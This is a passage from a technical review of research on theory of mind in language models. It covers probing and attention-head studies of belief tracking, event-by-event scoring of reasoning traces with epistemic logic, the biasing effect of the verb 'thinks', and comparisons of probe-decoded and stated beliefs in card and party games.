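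The same study also shows how a probe can mislead. In layers 1 to 28 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the belief sentence or the reality sentence. However, the directions that control the answer at that position did not carry this information.

These findings affect where researchers should place a probe when they compare activations with text. A probe at the end of the story measures the information needed to work out Noor's belief, which is what changed and whether she saw it. If the probe decodes "almond" and the model later writes "oat", the model may have combined this information only when the question required it, in which case it had no earlier estimate of her belief for the text to contradict.

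Moving the probe to the end of the question creates other problems. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained to recognise "beer" might find nothing in layers 34 to 52, because the model represents the answer there only as "the first drink", though a probe trained to tell first from second could succeed. After layer 56 the word itself is present, but the model is about to write it, so comparing the probe's result with the written answer would be nearly circular.

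The account may also explain the earlier probing results. Zhu and colleagues' closing statements did not mention Noor, so processing them did not require her belief in particular. That may be why the best head barely beat the ceiling for separately stored facts. Bortoletto and colleagues did name her, which could have triggered a lookback, but Llama-2-13B did little better. Its poor score on CausalToM suggests that it may not have had a reliable lookback mechanism.

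In a reasoning trace, the model's own text can require it to state what a character believes. After the model writes "Noor thinks the pitcher contains", the next word has to name the milk, and a lookback could supply it. Such points would be natural places to put a probe. The patching studies do not test whether lookbacks work this way in reasoning traces, because their models answer straight after the prompt.

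### Belief-specific heads or general state tracking

A lookback could serve any task that requires retrieving a stored item, so models may not have any machinery specifically for beliefs. *Mechanist* makes the strongest claim that they do. Its prompts give a person a false belief about a known fact. For example, James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. One kind of question, which the paper calls PB for "personal belief" (meaning the model's own), asks where the final really is. The other kind, AB for "attributed belief", asks where James thinks it is.

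The system ranked attention heads by how sensitive the probability of the correct answer was to their parameters. It then set the output of the top-ranked heads to zero. In Pythia-1B, one head in layer 4 mattered most for AB questions, and three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 mattered most for PB questions.

| Pythia-1B | Correct about reality (PB) | Correct about James (AB) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78% | 86% |
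| AB head removed | 71% | 34% |
| Three PB heads removed | 21% | 100% |

The test compares the probabilities of two answers, so a model that had lost all relevant information should score around 50%. Both scores after heads were removed are well below that, which means the model usually gave the wrong answer the higher probability. Without the AB head, it tended to give the real location when asked about James. *Mechanist* likens this to egocentric interference in people, whose own knowledge can override their judgement of what someone else thinks. Without the PB heads, it tended to give James's belief when asked about reality, which resembles altercentric interference, where another person's belief distorts one's own judgement. Removing random heads had little effect.

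The system also used a small classifier to identify the kind of question in the prompt from the model's activations, then amplified whichever of these heads matched it. Accuracy rose by 15.3 percentage points in Pythia-410M, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B. Adding an instruction to the prompt raised it by at most 3.1 points. The largest gain fits the theory poorly, because the paper's summary lists no clean localisation of the heads in Pythia-410M, so amplifying heads can evidently help even where the evidence that they are dedicated to belief is weak.

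A more basic difficulty is that the prompts state James's belief, so a model can answer the AB question by copying "Los Angeles" from the previous sentence, without working out anything about James. The results fit this simpler explanation well. The AB head might do the copying, and the PB heads might suppress it when the question is about reality, which would explain why removing them raised AB accuracy to 100%. AB performance also developed early in pretraining and PB performance later, as expected if the model learned to copy before it learned to suppress copying.

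Steele and colleagues' results show that the prompts leave out the step where a model infers a belief from what a character saw. When they reversed who saw what, inferred beliefs changed in about 99% of cases, while adding a sentence about visibility almost never changed a stated belief. Their study also gives some reason to think the *Mechanist* heads could matter for inferred beliefs. In base models, directions that controlled stated beliefs were largely effective on inferred ones too, so the two kinds share a later stage of processing. The heads might belong to that stage, but they cannot explain how the model makes the inference.

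To show that an attention head is specific to belief, researchers need a comparison task with the same structure but no believer. Sahin (2026) used photographs for this in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*. A photograph taken before an object moves still shows the old location, just as a person who missed the move still believes the object is there. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Sahin identified heads in the middle layers that track whether an initial representation differs from the current state of the world. These heads affected the answers in both tasks. A separate group in later layers retrieved the answer word, much as the answer lookback does in the same model. The study is an undergraduate thesis on a single model, and finding heads that the two tasks share does not rule out others that are needed only for beliefs. Even so, its control tests whether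 heads are specific to belief more directly than anything in *Mechanist*.

Tang and colleagues found a similar mechanism in prompts that involve objects but no characters. When CodeLlama-13B processes an instruction to put something in a box, groups of heads pass along the item's position in the text and then retrieve the item, as in a lookback. They also found that the model handles "remove" with a tag that suppresses the removed item's name globally. If a model treated the swap in Noor's story as removing the oat milk, the same tag would suppress "oat" even when the question was about Noor, and the model would appear not to understand her perspective.

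General state tracking therefore explains more of the evidence than dedicated belief machinery does. The estimate a model retrieves when asked about Noor is an attributed belief, whatever machinery produces it. But a probe that appears to detect her false belief may only be detecting that some record in the story is out of date. Researchers could check this by running the probe on stories about outdated photographs.

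## What models write when they reason about a character's belief

Anyone can read a reasoning trace without training a probe, but grading one takes more work. A trace can contain a dozen statements about who knows what before the answer, and most theory-of-mind tests grade only the answer. A model can therefore get full marks by guessing correctly or by making two mistakes that cancel out.

### Scoring a trace event by event

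Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *DEL-ToM*, also grade the intermediate steps. Their answer key gives a character's correct belief after every event. They compute it with dynamic epistemic logic, a formal system for how beliefs change as people witness or miss events. In their example, John, Mary and Alice are in the kitchen. John puts some chocolate in the drawer and leaves, and Mary then moves the chocolate to the table. Suppose John later comes back and sees it there.

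The logic describes beliefs with possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. Write w R v to mean that in world w a character considers world v possible. Then

the character believes p in w exactly when p is true in every v such that w R v.

After John leaves, the logic needs only one world, w, with the chocolate in the drawer. Everyone considers w possible and nothing else.

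Mary's move is harder to represent, because the characters differ about what has happened. The logic uses two events, m, in which Mary moves the chocolate, and n, in which nothing happens. The real event is m. Mary and Alice see it, so they consider only m possible, while John is out of the room and considers only n possible. An operation called the product update then pairs each world with each event that could occur in it, and works out what everyone now considers possible:

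(w, e) R′ (v, f) exactly when w R v and e Q f,

where e Q f means that the character considers f possible when e happens. The result is two worlds. In (w, m), the actual one, the chocolate is on the table, and in (w, n) it is still in the drawer. John considers only (w, n) possible, so he believes that the chocolate is in the drawer. The same relations give beliefs about beliefs. Mary considers only (w, m) possible, and in that world John considers only (w, n) possible, so Mary believes that John believes the chocolate is in the drawer.

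When John returns and sees the chocolate, the event can set the chocolate's location to "table" in every world, which leaves him with a world he considers possible. It also seems natural to let the event happen only in worlds where the chocolate is already on the table, but that update would delete (w, n), the only world he considered possible. With no worlds left, he would count as believing everything, including that the chocolate is in both places.

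The finished key can be compared with a trace line by line. The trace here is invented.

| Event | John's correct belief | What the trace states about John | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three are in the kitchen | None yet | He has no belief about any chocolate | Right |
| John puts the chocolate in the drawer | Drawer | He thinks it is in the drawer | Right |
| John leaves | Drawer | Nothing | Missing |
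| Mary moves it to the table | Drawer | He thinks it is on the table | Wrong |
| John returns and sees it | Table | He thinks it is on the table | Right |

This trace ends with the right answer about where John will look, so a test that graded only the answer would miss the error over Mary's move. The missing statement does little harm, because leaving the room does not change what John believes about the chocolate. An omission at Mary's move would matter more, because her move makes his belief false. Wu and colleagues label steps only as correct or incorrect. To discourage omissions, they prompt the model to restate the belief after each line of the story and to write "Null" when a character has no belief yet.

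The answer key depends on assumptions about who notices what. The logic does not infer, for example, that John cannot see into the kitchen, so that fact has to be supplied. Wu and colleagues can supply such facts automatically because their stories come from the script behind Hi-ToM, a benchmark about characters who enter rooms, move objects and leave. Some of the rules are only conventions. For example, a listener who left the room before the speaker believes what the speaker tells him about where an object is. A trace that gave the listener a reason for doubt would lose marks, though many readers might agree with it.

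Wu and colleagues used 20,000 of these stories to train a second model that scores each written belief. They then had small models write up to 1,024 traces per question and used the scores to choose an answer. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 47.4% to 81.0%, and Qwen3-4B's from 75.1% to 84.5%. A majority vote among the same traces did not help. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, since the researchers report the best of four ways of combining the scores. Traces with sounder belief statements seem to end in better answers, but the format guarantees part of that connection, because each step restates the belief that the question asks about and so the last step already contains the answer.

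*Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind* (2026) lists the valid chains of reasoning for a set of classic and altered false-belief tasks. It proposes one metric for whether a model's chain is correct and another for whether its answer is faithful to that chain, since a model can reason correctly and then give an answer that doesn't follow. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a story in which Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside and walks to the cashier. A model correctly answers that Mary doesn't know about the mould, but when asked what she will do next, it often answers that she will report the mould instead of paying.

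### What real traces contain

Researchers have not yet scored many traces from large reasoning models this way, and much of the evidence consists of quoted examples. The fullest set comes from *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026). They gave Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini several standard psychological tests, on which the models made few mistakes. They also wrote 14 new items based on edits that Tomer Ullman published in 2023. In one of Ullman's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", but the bag is transparent, so she can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that she believes it is full of chocolate.

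The newer models did much better on most of the edits. Claude earned 10 of the 14 available points when it reasoned first and 7 when it did not. But no model fully solved the four items in which a character could see the object, either because its container was transparent or because it lay on top of something. GPT-5 earned half marks on the two items with transparent containers, and every other score on the four items was zero.

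In one of them, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school. Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase and goes out, and Adu comes home. The intended answer is that Adu will see the flower on the suitcase. Claude's reasoning lists the six events in order and correctly notes that Adu does not know about the move. It then calls the story "a classic false belief task" and concludes that he will look on the chest. By the scoring above, none of its statements about Adu's absence is wrong, but the reasoning does not update his belief when he returns and can see the room.

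The trace does not show whether the label led Claude to its answer. Claude may have recognised a familiar puzzle and given the familiar answer, or it may have failed to infer that a flower on a suitcase is in plain view and then added an apt description. De Haan and colleagues argue against the first explanation. They point out that the models also improved on tests where this shortcut would not help, and suggest that the hard items require a reader to picture the scene.

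DeepSeek-R1 made a different kind of error. In the story it was given, a friend tells Jake that a shoe box contains toys and that he should ignore the label, which says "nike shoes". Jake believes him. The story then says that Jake finds the box, reads the label and is delighted, and R1 has to judge whether this last part is true. R1 repeatedly writes that Jake knows about the toys, and at one point concludes that he would not be delighted. It then writes that the story says he is, and answers "true". Its statements about Jake's belief are largely right throughout, but it alternates between answering from that belief and answering from the story's words. Scoring only the belief statements would not reveal this problem.

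Grok-3-mini's trace on a story about sarcasm shows plainer indecision. A father walks into a kitchen covered in flour and remarks on how clean everything is. Grok lists four possible reasons for the remark, including sarcasm, and eventually concludes that the father has not noticed the mess.

An exchange with Claude, with its reasoning switched off, gives another reason to be cautious about explanations in general. In the scenario, Jake himself puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes". Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, Claude changed its answer to toys and said Jake had just put them there. Both explanations were fluent, and each supported the answer Claude was giving at the time.

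R1 and Grok-3-mini show their full traces, while Claude and GPT-5 return summaries that may leave things out. Claude's full trace might therefore have included the update about Adu's return that is missing from its summary. GPT-5's summaries omitted so much that the researchers asked it for an explanation afterwards. Young cites work suggesting that internal traces may be more faithful than the text users see, which is another reason to distinguish summaries from full traces.

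### Confusion and written records

Du, Hou and colleagues (2025) used a larger sample in *Active Confusion Expression in Large Language Models*, comparing 100 questions that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly with 100 that it answered wrongly. The traces behind wrong answers were longer and contained more words such as "tricky", "ambiguous" and "confused". Some contained repeated doubts about the model's own conclusions, introduced by "Alternatively, perhaps". Du and colleagues conclude that the model confuses the state of the world with what a character believes. The word counts cannot establish this, because a story that was hard for another reason would also produce more errors, more hesitation and longer traces.

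Their remedy is a written record of the story that tracks where objects and characters are over time, which they call a textual world model. Whenever one of 15 confusion words appears in a trace, the system interrupts the model, inserts the relevant part of the record and lets it continue. They did not test this on R1 itself. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model derived from R1, accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 69.3% to 76.7% with up to three insertions per question. With up to five, accuracy rose to 79.3% and average token use fell by more than half. Qwen3-32B gained less than two percentage points on each of three benchmarks.

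Most of the improvement came from the information in the record, rather than from inserting it when the model wrote that it was confused. When Du and colleagues triggered the insertions with ordinary connectives such as "however" and "alternatively", accuracy still reached 74.0%. It is unclear which information helped, because the record is meant to relate the facts of the story to the characters' beliefs and may supply some of those beliefs directly.

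*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) suggests a sharper test. It gives the model verified states of the story, worked out in a formal planning language. If the model then answers correctly, it probably failed earlier because it lost track of events. Errors that remain are stronger evidence that it cannot reason about beliefs. Applied to traces, the test would distinguish a model that lost track of the chocolate from one that tracked it correctly but was wrong about what John knew.

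GPT-5 scored 96% on Hi-ToM without any help, so confusion over long event chains is mainly a problem for weaker models. Writing longer reasoning also helps some of these weaker models. In Du and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B scored 56.3% on Hi-ToM in its standard mode and 88.0% in its reasoning mode.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that reasoning models have no consistent advantage on theory-of-mind tasks. It also reports that long deliberation can lower accuracy, and that models sometimes match the answer options against the story without deducing anything. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that reasoning models write much longer traces for questions about mental states than for factual ones, but that trace length is unrelated to performance.

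Some of its benchmark results, which de Haan and colleagues reprint, show how extra reasoning can affect accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini lets users choose how much reasoning effort it uses. On a paraphrased version of ToMi, moving from low to high effort raised its accuracy on false-belief questions from 62.5% to 99.5% but lowered its accuracy on true-belief questions from 65.5% to 28.5%, leaving the average unchanged. With more reasoning, the model became more likely to attribute a false belief, whether or not the character had one. The drop in true-belief accuracy did not occur in every reasoning model. The larger o1 also did far better on false beliefs than on true ones, but more effort somewhat improved its true-belief score.

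### The effect of the word "thinks"

A tendency to attribute false beliefs could come from the plot, because so many stories of this kind are false-belief tests, or from particular words. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested this with 17 open-weight models and 192 versions of 12 short stories. In each story, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it while the first is either watching or absent. Each version ends with an unfinished sentence, which in half of them says what the character thinks ("John thinks the wine is in the") and in the other half describes an action ("John goes to get the wine from the"). The researchers counted whichever of the two locations the model gave the higher probability as its answer.

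Across the models, the word "thinks" improved accuracy when the character had a false belief and reduced it when the belief was true. The effect is clear in OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. The researchers searched that data to confirm that it did not contain the stories. These are the scores at the end of pretraining.

| Model size | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" |
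|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% |
| 7B | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13B | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32B | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

With "thinks" in the sentence, the 13-billion-parameter model usually chose the object's original location, whether or not the character had watched the move. It chose that location in 94% of false-belief stories, where it is correct, and in 81% of true-belief stories, where it is wrong. There are only two possible answers, so the 81% follows from the 19% in the last column. The 94% alone is therefore weak evidence that the model understands false beliefs well. The gap between the two kinds of story was 13 percentage points with "thinks" and 44 with "goes to get". In true-belief stories, replacing "goes to get" with "thinks" raised the share of original-location answers from 10% to 81%, which is a larger difference than either of those gaps.

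Kouwenhoven and colleagues explain this by how people use the word. Someone who says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" usually isn't sure that Bo went, or knows that he didn't, because otherwise "knows" would be the better verb. A model trained on a lot of such text may learn that "thinks" signals a false belief. In one of the OLMo 2 models, adding an activation direction associated with "thinks" shifted answers to the "goes to get" questions much as the word itself does.

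People show the same bias. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave the 192 texts to 41 open-weight models and compared the results with data from 613 people. The effect of "thinks" on people fell almost exactly in the middle of the range for models. What the character had seen influenced people more than it influenced any of the models, and only 14 of the 41 models responded to it reliably. The best models chose the right location 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. Sensitivity to the word therefore doesn't prove that a reader is ignoring the events. Many of these models share the human bias but lack people's sensitivity to what the character saw.

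Neither study let the models write anything before answering. This matters most for the models trained to reason, in which Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the verb had a stronger effect. Their result describes how those models complete a sentence immediately, and the models might do better if they first worked through the story in text.

### Following events or following words

The bias is a particular worry for traces about beliefs because they are made up of sentences with "thinks". In Wu and colleagues' sample trace, every step ends with a sentence of the form "Owen thinks Liam thinks Chloe thinks the celery is in". A model with the same bias as the 13-billion-parameter model would tend to complete "John thinks the chocolate is in the" with "drawer" even if John had watched Mary move it. In the false-belief version, its trace would list the events accurately, state the right belief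 and join the two with "so", even though the model had based the belief on the verb "thinks" rather than on the events. Earlier sentences might also counteract the bias, since "John watched Mary move it" is a strong cue that John knows the new location. Only a test on traces could show which of these happens.

A phrase such as "does not see" raises a similar doubt. Noor's story includes a sentence stating that she does not see the swap, and a model can repeat this in its trace without working out anything about her view of the counter. One way to tell copying from inference is to delete that sentence and place Noor in the storeroom during the swap, leaving the events otherwise the same. The model should still write that she believes the pitcher holds oat milk. Another way is to keep the sentence but add that her coworker tells her about the swap a minute later. The stated belief and the answer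 should then both change to almond milk.

Existing studies cover parts of this design. Kouwenhoven and colleagues changed a task's closing words but not its events, and the models' answers changed when they should not have. When Ullman changed what the character could see but kept the misleading label, the answer stayed the same although it should have changed. Both results concern only answers. De Haan and colleagues also read the reasoning, and in Adu's case neither the reasoning nor the answer accounted for the flower's visible position. *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind* provides altered tasks and annotated chains of reasoning that could be used to study the same question systematically.

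If the answer changed but the trace stayed the same, the trace would have left out something that affected the answer, as in the hint test. If only the trace changed, the answer would not have depended on the stated belief. If both changed, the edited story could still have affected each separately.

To find out whether the trace produced the answer, researchers have to edit the trace without changing the story. Young describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut traces short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased them, then looked at the effect on the answer. In John's case, a researcher could replace "he thinks it is in the drawer" with "he thinks it is on the table" and let the model continue. If the model then answered "table", the written statement would have influenced the answer. But the model would have read that statement like any other text, so the result would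 not show whether it had worked out John's belief before writing about it. If the model still answered "drawer", it might have relied on an earlier estimate or gone back to the story and corrected the mistake. The text would be the same in either case, and only reading the activations from before the sentence could help tell them apart.

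## Decoded beliefs compared with stated beliefs

In a card game, a model cannot see its opponent's card, but researchers can. They can therefore compare the actual card with what a probe decodes about it from the model's activations and with what the model says about it when asked. Sobotka and colleagues did this in three games with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss 20B. They concluded that the models' decoded beliefs are usually more accurate than their stated ones.

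The stated beliefs in this study are replies to direct questions that the models had to answer immediately. A model that names the wrong card when it must answer immediately might name the right one after some written reasoning, so the result may not apply to reasoning traces.

### Three games with hidden information

In the simplest game, two players each choose A or B at the same time, over repeated rounds. The model can see a payoff table that gives the points for each combination of choices. The opponent plays A with a fixed, hidden probability, which the model has to estimate from up to 30 rounds of history. In a variant with no history, the hidden quantity is the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by changing strategy alone.

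Generalized Kuhn Poker is a simplified poker game for three players. Each gets one card from a deck numbered 1 to 20, and they bet for up to three rounds. The highest card among the players who have not folded wins. The model has to infer an opponent's card from that opponent's bets.

The Chameleon is a party game for four players. Everyone sees a category, such as historical periods, and 16 possible secret words. Three players know the secret word, and the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. In one printed example, the secret word is "industrial revolution" and the clues are "factory", "innovation", "steam" and "coal". The informed players have to identify the chameleon, who has to work out the word.

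To decode a belief, Sobotka and colleagues ask the model for its next move and save its activations at the last token of the prompt, before it writes anything. They then train a linear probe to predict the true value of the hidden quantity from these activations. To obtain the stated belief, they give the model the same information but end the prompt with a question, such as which card Player 0 most likely has. For cards, words and players, they compare the probabilities the model assigns to the possible replies. For strategies, the model writes out the probabilities.

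| Hidden quantity | What it concerns | Test games | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's strategy | How the opponent tends to play | 800 | Decoded |
| Nash equilibrium | The payoffs alone | 800 | Decoded |
| Opponent's card | What another player privately holds | 400 | Decoded |
| Chameleon's identity | Another player's private role | 230 | Decoded |
| Secret word | What the other players privately know | 230 | Stated |

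The decoded beliefs also beat random guessing and a baseline that always gives the most common value. The stated beliefs were sometimes barely better than the most-common-value baseline, and for the Nash equilibrium they were worse. But only the last three rows resemble attributed beliefs, and the decoded belief was more accurate in two of them. None of the five rows involves an opponent's mistaken belief, as a false-belief task does.

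Sobotka and colleagues attribute the secret-word result to the way they read the activations. They measured how closely the activations aligned with the model's own vectors for the 16 candidate words, rather than training a probe. They say a standard probe does not suit words because words, unlike cards, have no order. That can't be the whole reason, since players' identities have no order either and the researchers probed those in the usual way. The number of words is a more obvious obstacle. With 73 categories of 16 words and 1,168 games, there was only one game per word, so a trained probe would have had no earlier example of the word it needed to recognise.

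This exception is the only comparison in which the stated belief did better than the decoded one. It is also the only one in which the decoding method did not learn from the true answers, apart from the choice of layer. The other four results may therefore depend on training, but the method used here is too crude to show that they do.

The pattern is fairly robust. It held when the labels for actions and cards changed, when the prompt presented information in a different order, and when the first game was rewritten to be about a chief executive choosing business strategies. Qwen3 models without fine-tuning mostly showed it too, so fine-tuning is probably not the main reason models state less than a probe can decode.

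### Accuracy over several inference steps

Sobotka and colleagues also tested how well decoded and stated beliefs hold up when the inference gets longer. They told the model that its opponent in the A-or-B game was one of two types, and asked which type it was.

- **One step:** each type plays A with its own stated probability. The model has to estimate how often the opponent plays A and match it to the closer type.
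- **Two steps:** rounds are either blue or red, and each type has a different probability for each colour.
- **Three steps:** the prompt gives a payoff table for each type but no probabilities, so the model first has to work out how each type would play in equilibrium.

With one step, the larger models' beliefs were right more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With two steps, accuracy fell below 65%. With three, it levelled off or fell further, in some cases almost to chance. Accuracy declined for both decoded and stated beliefs. It declined in the same way with a more flexible probe that had two hidden layers, which makes it less likely that the models had identified the opponent's type in a form that a linear probe could not read.

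These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how well anyone could do. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two limits. The floor is what simple inputs already predict, and the ceiling is what the full input can predict. The useful measure is then

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

On a statistical task where Garg could calculate the floor and ceiling for a probe's score exactly, a change in the data cut the score from 0.64 to 0.40. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the share of the range between them that the probe recovered went from 0.78 to 0.82. The score fell because the data contained less information about the target, and the model's representation was no worse than before.

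Something similar could explain part of the decline in the games. In Sobotka and colleagues' one-step example, the two types play A with probabilities 0.28 and 0.63, and the history covers eight rounds. An ideal observer who initially considered both types equally likely would identify the right one about 85% of the time, so an accuracy above 75% could be quite close to the maximum possible.

In the printed three-step example, the first type's equilibrium probability q of playing A has to make the other player indifferent between A and B:

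3.7q + 9.1(1 − q) = 8.5q + 4.2(1 − q), so q ≈ 0.51.

The same calculation gives 0.70 for the second type. These two types are more alike than the pair in the one-step example, and after eight rounds an ideal observer would identify the right one only about 72% of the time. One pair of examples can't establish the average ceiling in either condition, but it shows that harder inference and weaker evidence can occur together.

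The drop from one step to two is more convincing evidence of a failure in the models. As Sobotka and colleagues note, a second pair of probabilities increases the chance that at least one pair separates the types, so the task should be easier for anyone who can combine the evidence. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, did better with two steps than with one.

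### How beliefs change with new evidence

A player should also revise its beliefs by the right amount after each move. Sobotka and colleagues measure this for decoded and stated beliefs by extending the Bayesian coherence coefficient, which *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced for the probabilities that models assign to words.

Suppose that type 1 plays A with probability 0.8 and type 2 plays it with probability 0.3. Bayes' theorem says that after each observed action,

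new odds = old odds × (probability of the action under type 1 / probability under type 2).

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition. If the opponent plays A, the log-odds of type 1 should rise by ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98, so a player who started at 50% should move to about 73%. If the model moves only from 50% to 60%, its log-odds rise by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

| Opponent's action | Correct change in log-odds | Correct new belief | Model's new belief | Model's change in log-odds |
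|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.98 | 73% | 60% | +0.41 |
| B | −1.25 | 22% | 37% | −0.52 |

The coefficient is the correlation between the correct changes and the model's changes across many games, calculated separately for each round. The model in this table would score 1 because its changes are always proportional to the correct ones, even though they are less than half as large. The researchers therefore also report the slope of the line relating the two sets of changes, which here is about 0.41. Neither number measures whether the belief is true, since a player who starts with the wrong opinion can still update it coherently.

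Poker and The Chameleon have no predefined probabilities for each bet or clue, so the researchers ask the model how it would act with each possible card, or with each player as the chameleon, and use the resulting probabilities. In these games, the coefficient tests whether the model's beliefs about others are consistent with how it would play itself.

In early rounds, decoded beliefs were substantially more coherent than stated ones. Coherence then fell for both, but more for the decoded beliefs. Their coefficient dropped below half its initial value by round 10 of the A-or-B game and by turn 3 of the other two games. For Llama 3.1 70B in the A-or-B game, the slope started near 1 and later fell below it, so the decoded beliefs generally moved in the right direction but by too little.

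Part of this decline may come from the measurement. Against an opponent of type 1 in the example above, the correct log-odds rise by an average of 0.8 × 0.98 − 0.2 × 1.25, or about 0.53, in each round. After ten rounds they typically reach 5.3, or 99.5% certainty. If a probe often misidentifies the type, training would discourage it from giving such extreme probabilities. Its readings would then level off and change less each round, even if the model kept taking in the evidence. This explanation fits poker and The Chameleon less well, because coherence halved within three turns in those games. It also can't explain why the stated beliefs of GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost coherence, because the researchers used no probes on those models. The decline was slower in the two of these models that wrote out their reasoning.

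### What the probe learns from the true answers

The claim that models know more than they say rests on an unequal comparison between a probe and the model, because only the probe is trained on correct answers, as in Zhu and colleagues' study. In poker, the researchers trained the probe on 65% of 2,000 hands. It therefore had 1,300 hands labeled with the opponent's card, and could have learned how these particular players bet when they hold a 4 or a 17. The model has only the current hand. If its activations merely recorded the bets, a probe could still use that record to guess the card fairly well, even though the model itself had never made a guess.

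The probe has a similar advantage in the A-or-B game. The researchers drew each opponent's probability of playing A uniformly between 0 and 1, but the model is not told this. Suppose the opponent has played one round and chose A. The question asks for the opponent's "most likely policy", which on this evidence is to play A 100% of the time. But the best estimate for someone who knows how the researchers chose the opponents is 67%. Across many such games, an answer of 100% would miss the true probability by 0.33 on average, and an answer of 67% by only 0.20. Through training, the probe learns to give estimates like 67%, so a model that replied "100%" would score worse even though it had read the history correctly and answered the question as worded. The difference shrinks as the history grows, so it can account for only part of the gap.

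Sobotka and colleagues address a related objection, that the probe might be doing the inference itself. They trained another linear predictor to give the same correct answers from the raw information in the prompt (the payoffs, the past actions, the round number and any description of the types). This predictor did almost as well as the probe on Llama's activations at predicting the opponent's strategy. It did no better than chance at predicting the Nash equilibrium and the opponent's type, while the probe did well above chance on both.

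Llama's activations contain information about the equilibrium and the type that the prompt does not supply in a simple form. The comparison provides little evidence about hidden knowledge of the opponent's strategy, because a predictor with no access to the model predicts that strategy almost as well as the probe does.

The reply has limits even where it works best. The equilibrium is a nonlinear function of the payoffs, so a linear predictor was bound to predict it poorly. As with Noor's protagonist label, a probe might assemble the equilibrium from nonlinear by-products of the model's processing that the model never uses. A nonlinear predictor trained on the raw information would be a more demanding baseline. Garg uses baselines of this kind to revisit four influential probing studies, and finds that the text alone largely explains some of their claims while others hold up. Sobotka and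 colleagues also ran their baseline only on Llama and only in the A-or-B game, so they have no such check for the opponent's card or the chameleon's identity, the two successes that most resemble attributed beliefs.

Another of their analyses measures how many labelled examples a probe needs to predict the opponent's type. They train the probe on some labelled examples, use it to predict the types in the next batch, then add that batch to the training examples and repeat. The result is the average number of bits needed to record each type, given the model's activations. With two equally likely types, this takes one bit without the activations. At the best layer, Llama's activations reduce it by a factor of 1.85, to about 0.54 bits, and gpt-oss 20B's by a factor of only 1.20. Llama's reduction suggests that its activations represent the type in an accessible form. But the analysis covers only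 the one-step task, and it lacks a baseline from the same calculation on the raw prompt.

The probe is fitted to the training games, so the comparison would be fairer if researchers also used those games to correct any consistent bias in the model's stated beliefs.

### When the final answer loses the information

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tried this kind of correction on a different task. They asked small language models whether a candidate conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half each differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not".

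Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES to all of them, so it was right exactly half the time and seemed not to distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. But a linear probe on its activations separated the two with an AUC of 0.964 on kinds of argument absent from the probe's training data. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen invalid one, and guessing gives 0.5.

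A model does not produce the word YES directly. It first gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, and the highest score wins. Villuri and colleagues looked at the margin

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO).

The margin was positive for every conclusion, so the model always answered YES, but the margin was usually larger for valid conclusions. Used as a score for validity, it had an AUC of 0.887 without any probe. It ranked the conclusions quite well, but the threshold of zero was too low. When the researchers used a threshold of about 2.9, fitted on other arguments, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%.

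| Qwen3 model | Answers correct | Margin (AUC) | Probe (AUC) | Correct with fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 81.0% |
| 4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 92.7% |
| 8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 94.2% |

The 8-billion-parameter model lost accuracy because it wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 replies. At all three sizes, most of what the probe could decode was already available in the scores for the two words. The remaining difference in AUC was 0.076 for the smallest model and about 0.01 for the larger ones. Putting four worked examples in the prompt helped the smallest model about as much as moving the threshold did, and mostly in the same way, by re-centring its margins while keeping much of their order.

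The models in the games may have a similar bias. A model that favours high cards, or Player 2, will often name the wrong card or player even if its probabilities shift sensibly with the evidence. The models certainly have such biases when they choose moves. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, strongly favours the letter A. Averaging across cases with different right answers hides these biases. A correction fitted on the training hands, with one adjustment for each card, would show how much of the gap in poker comes from the last step.

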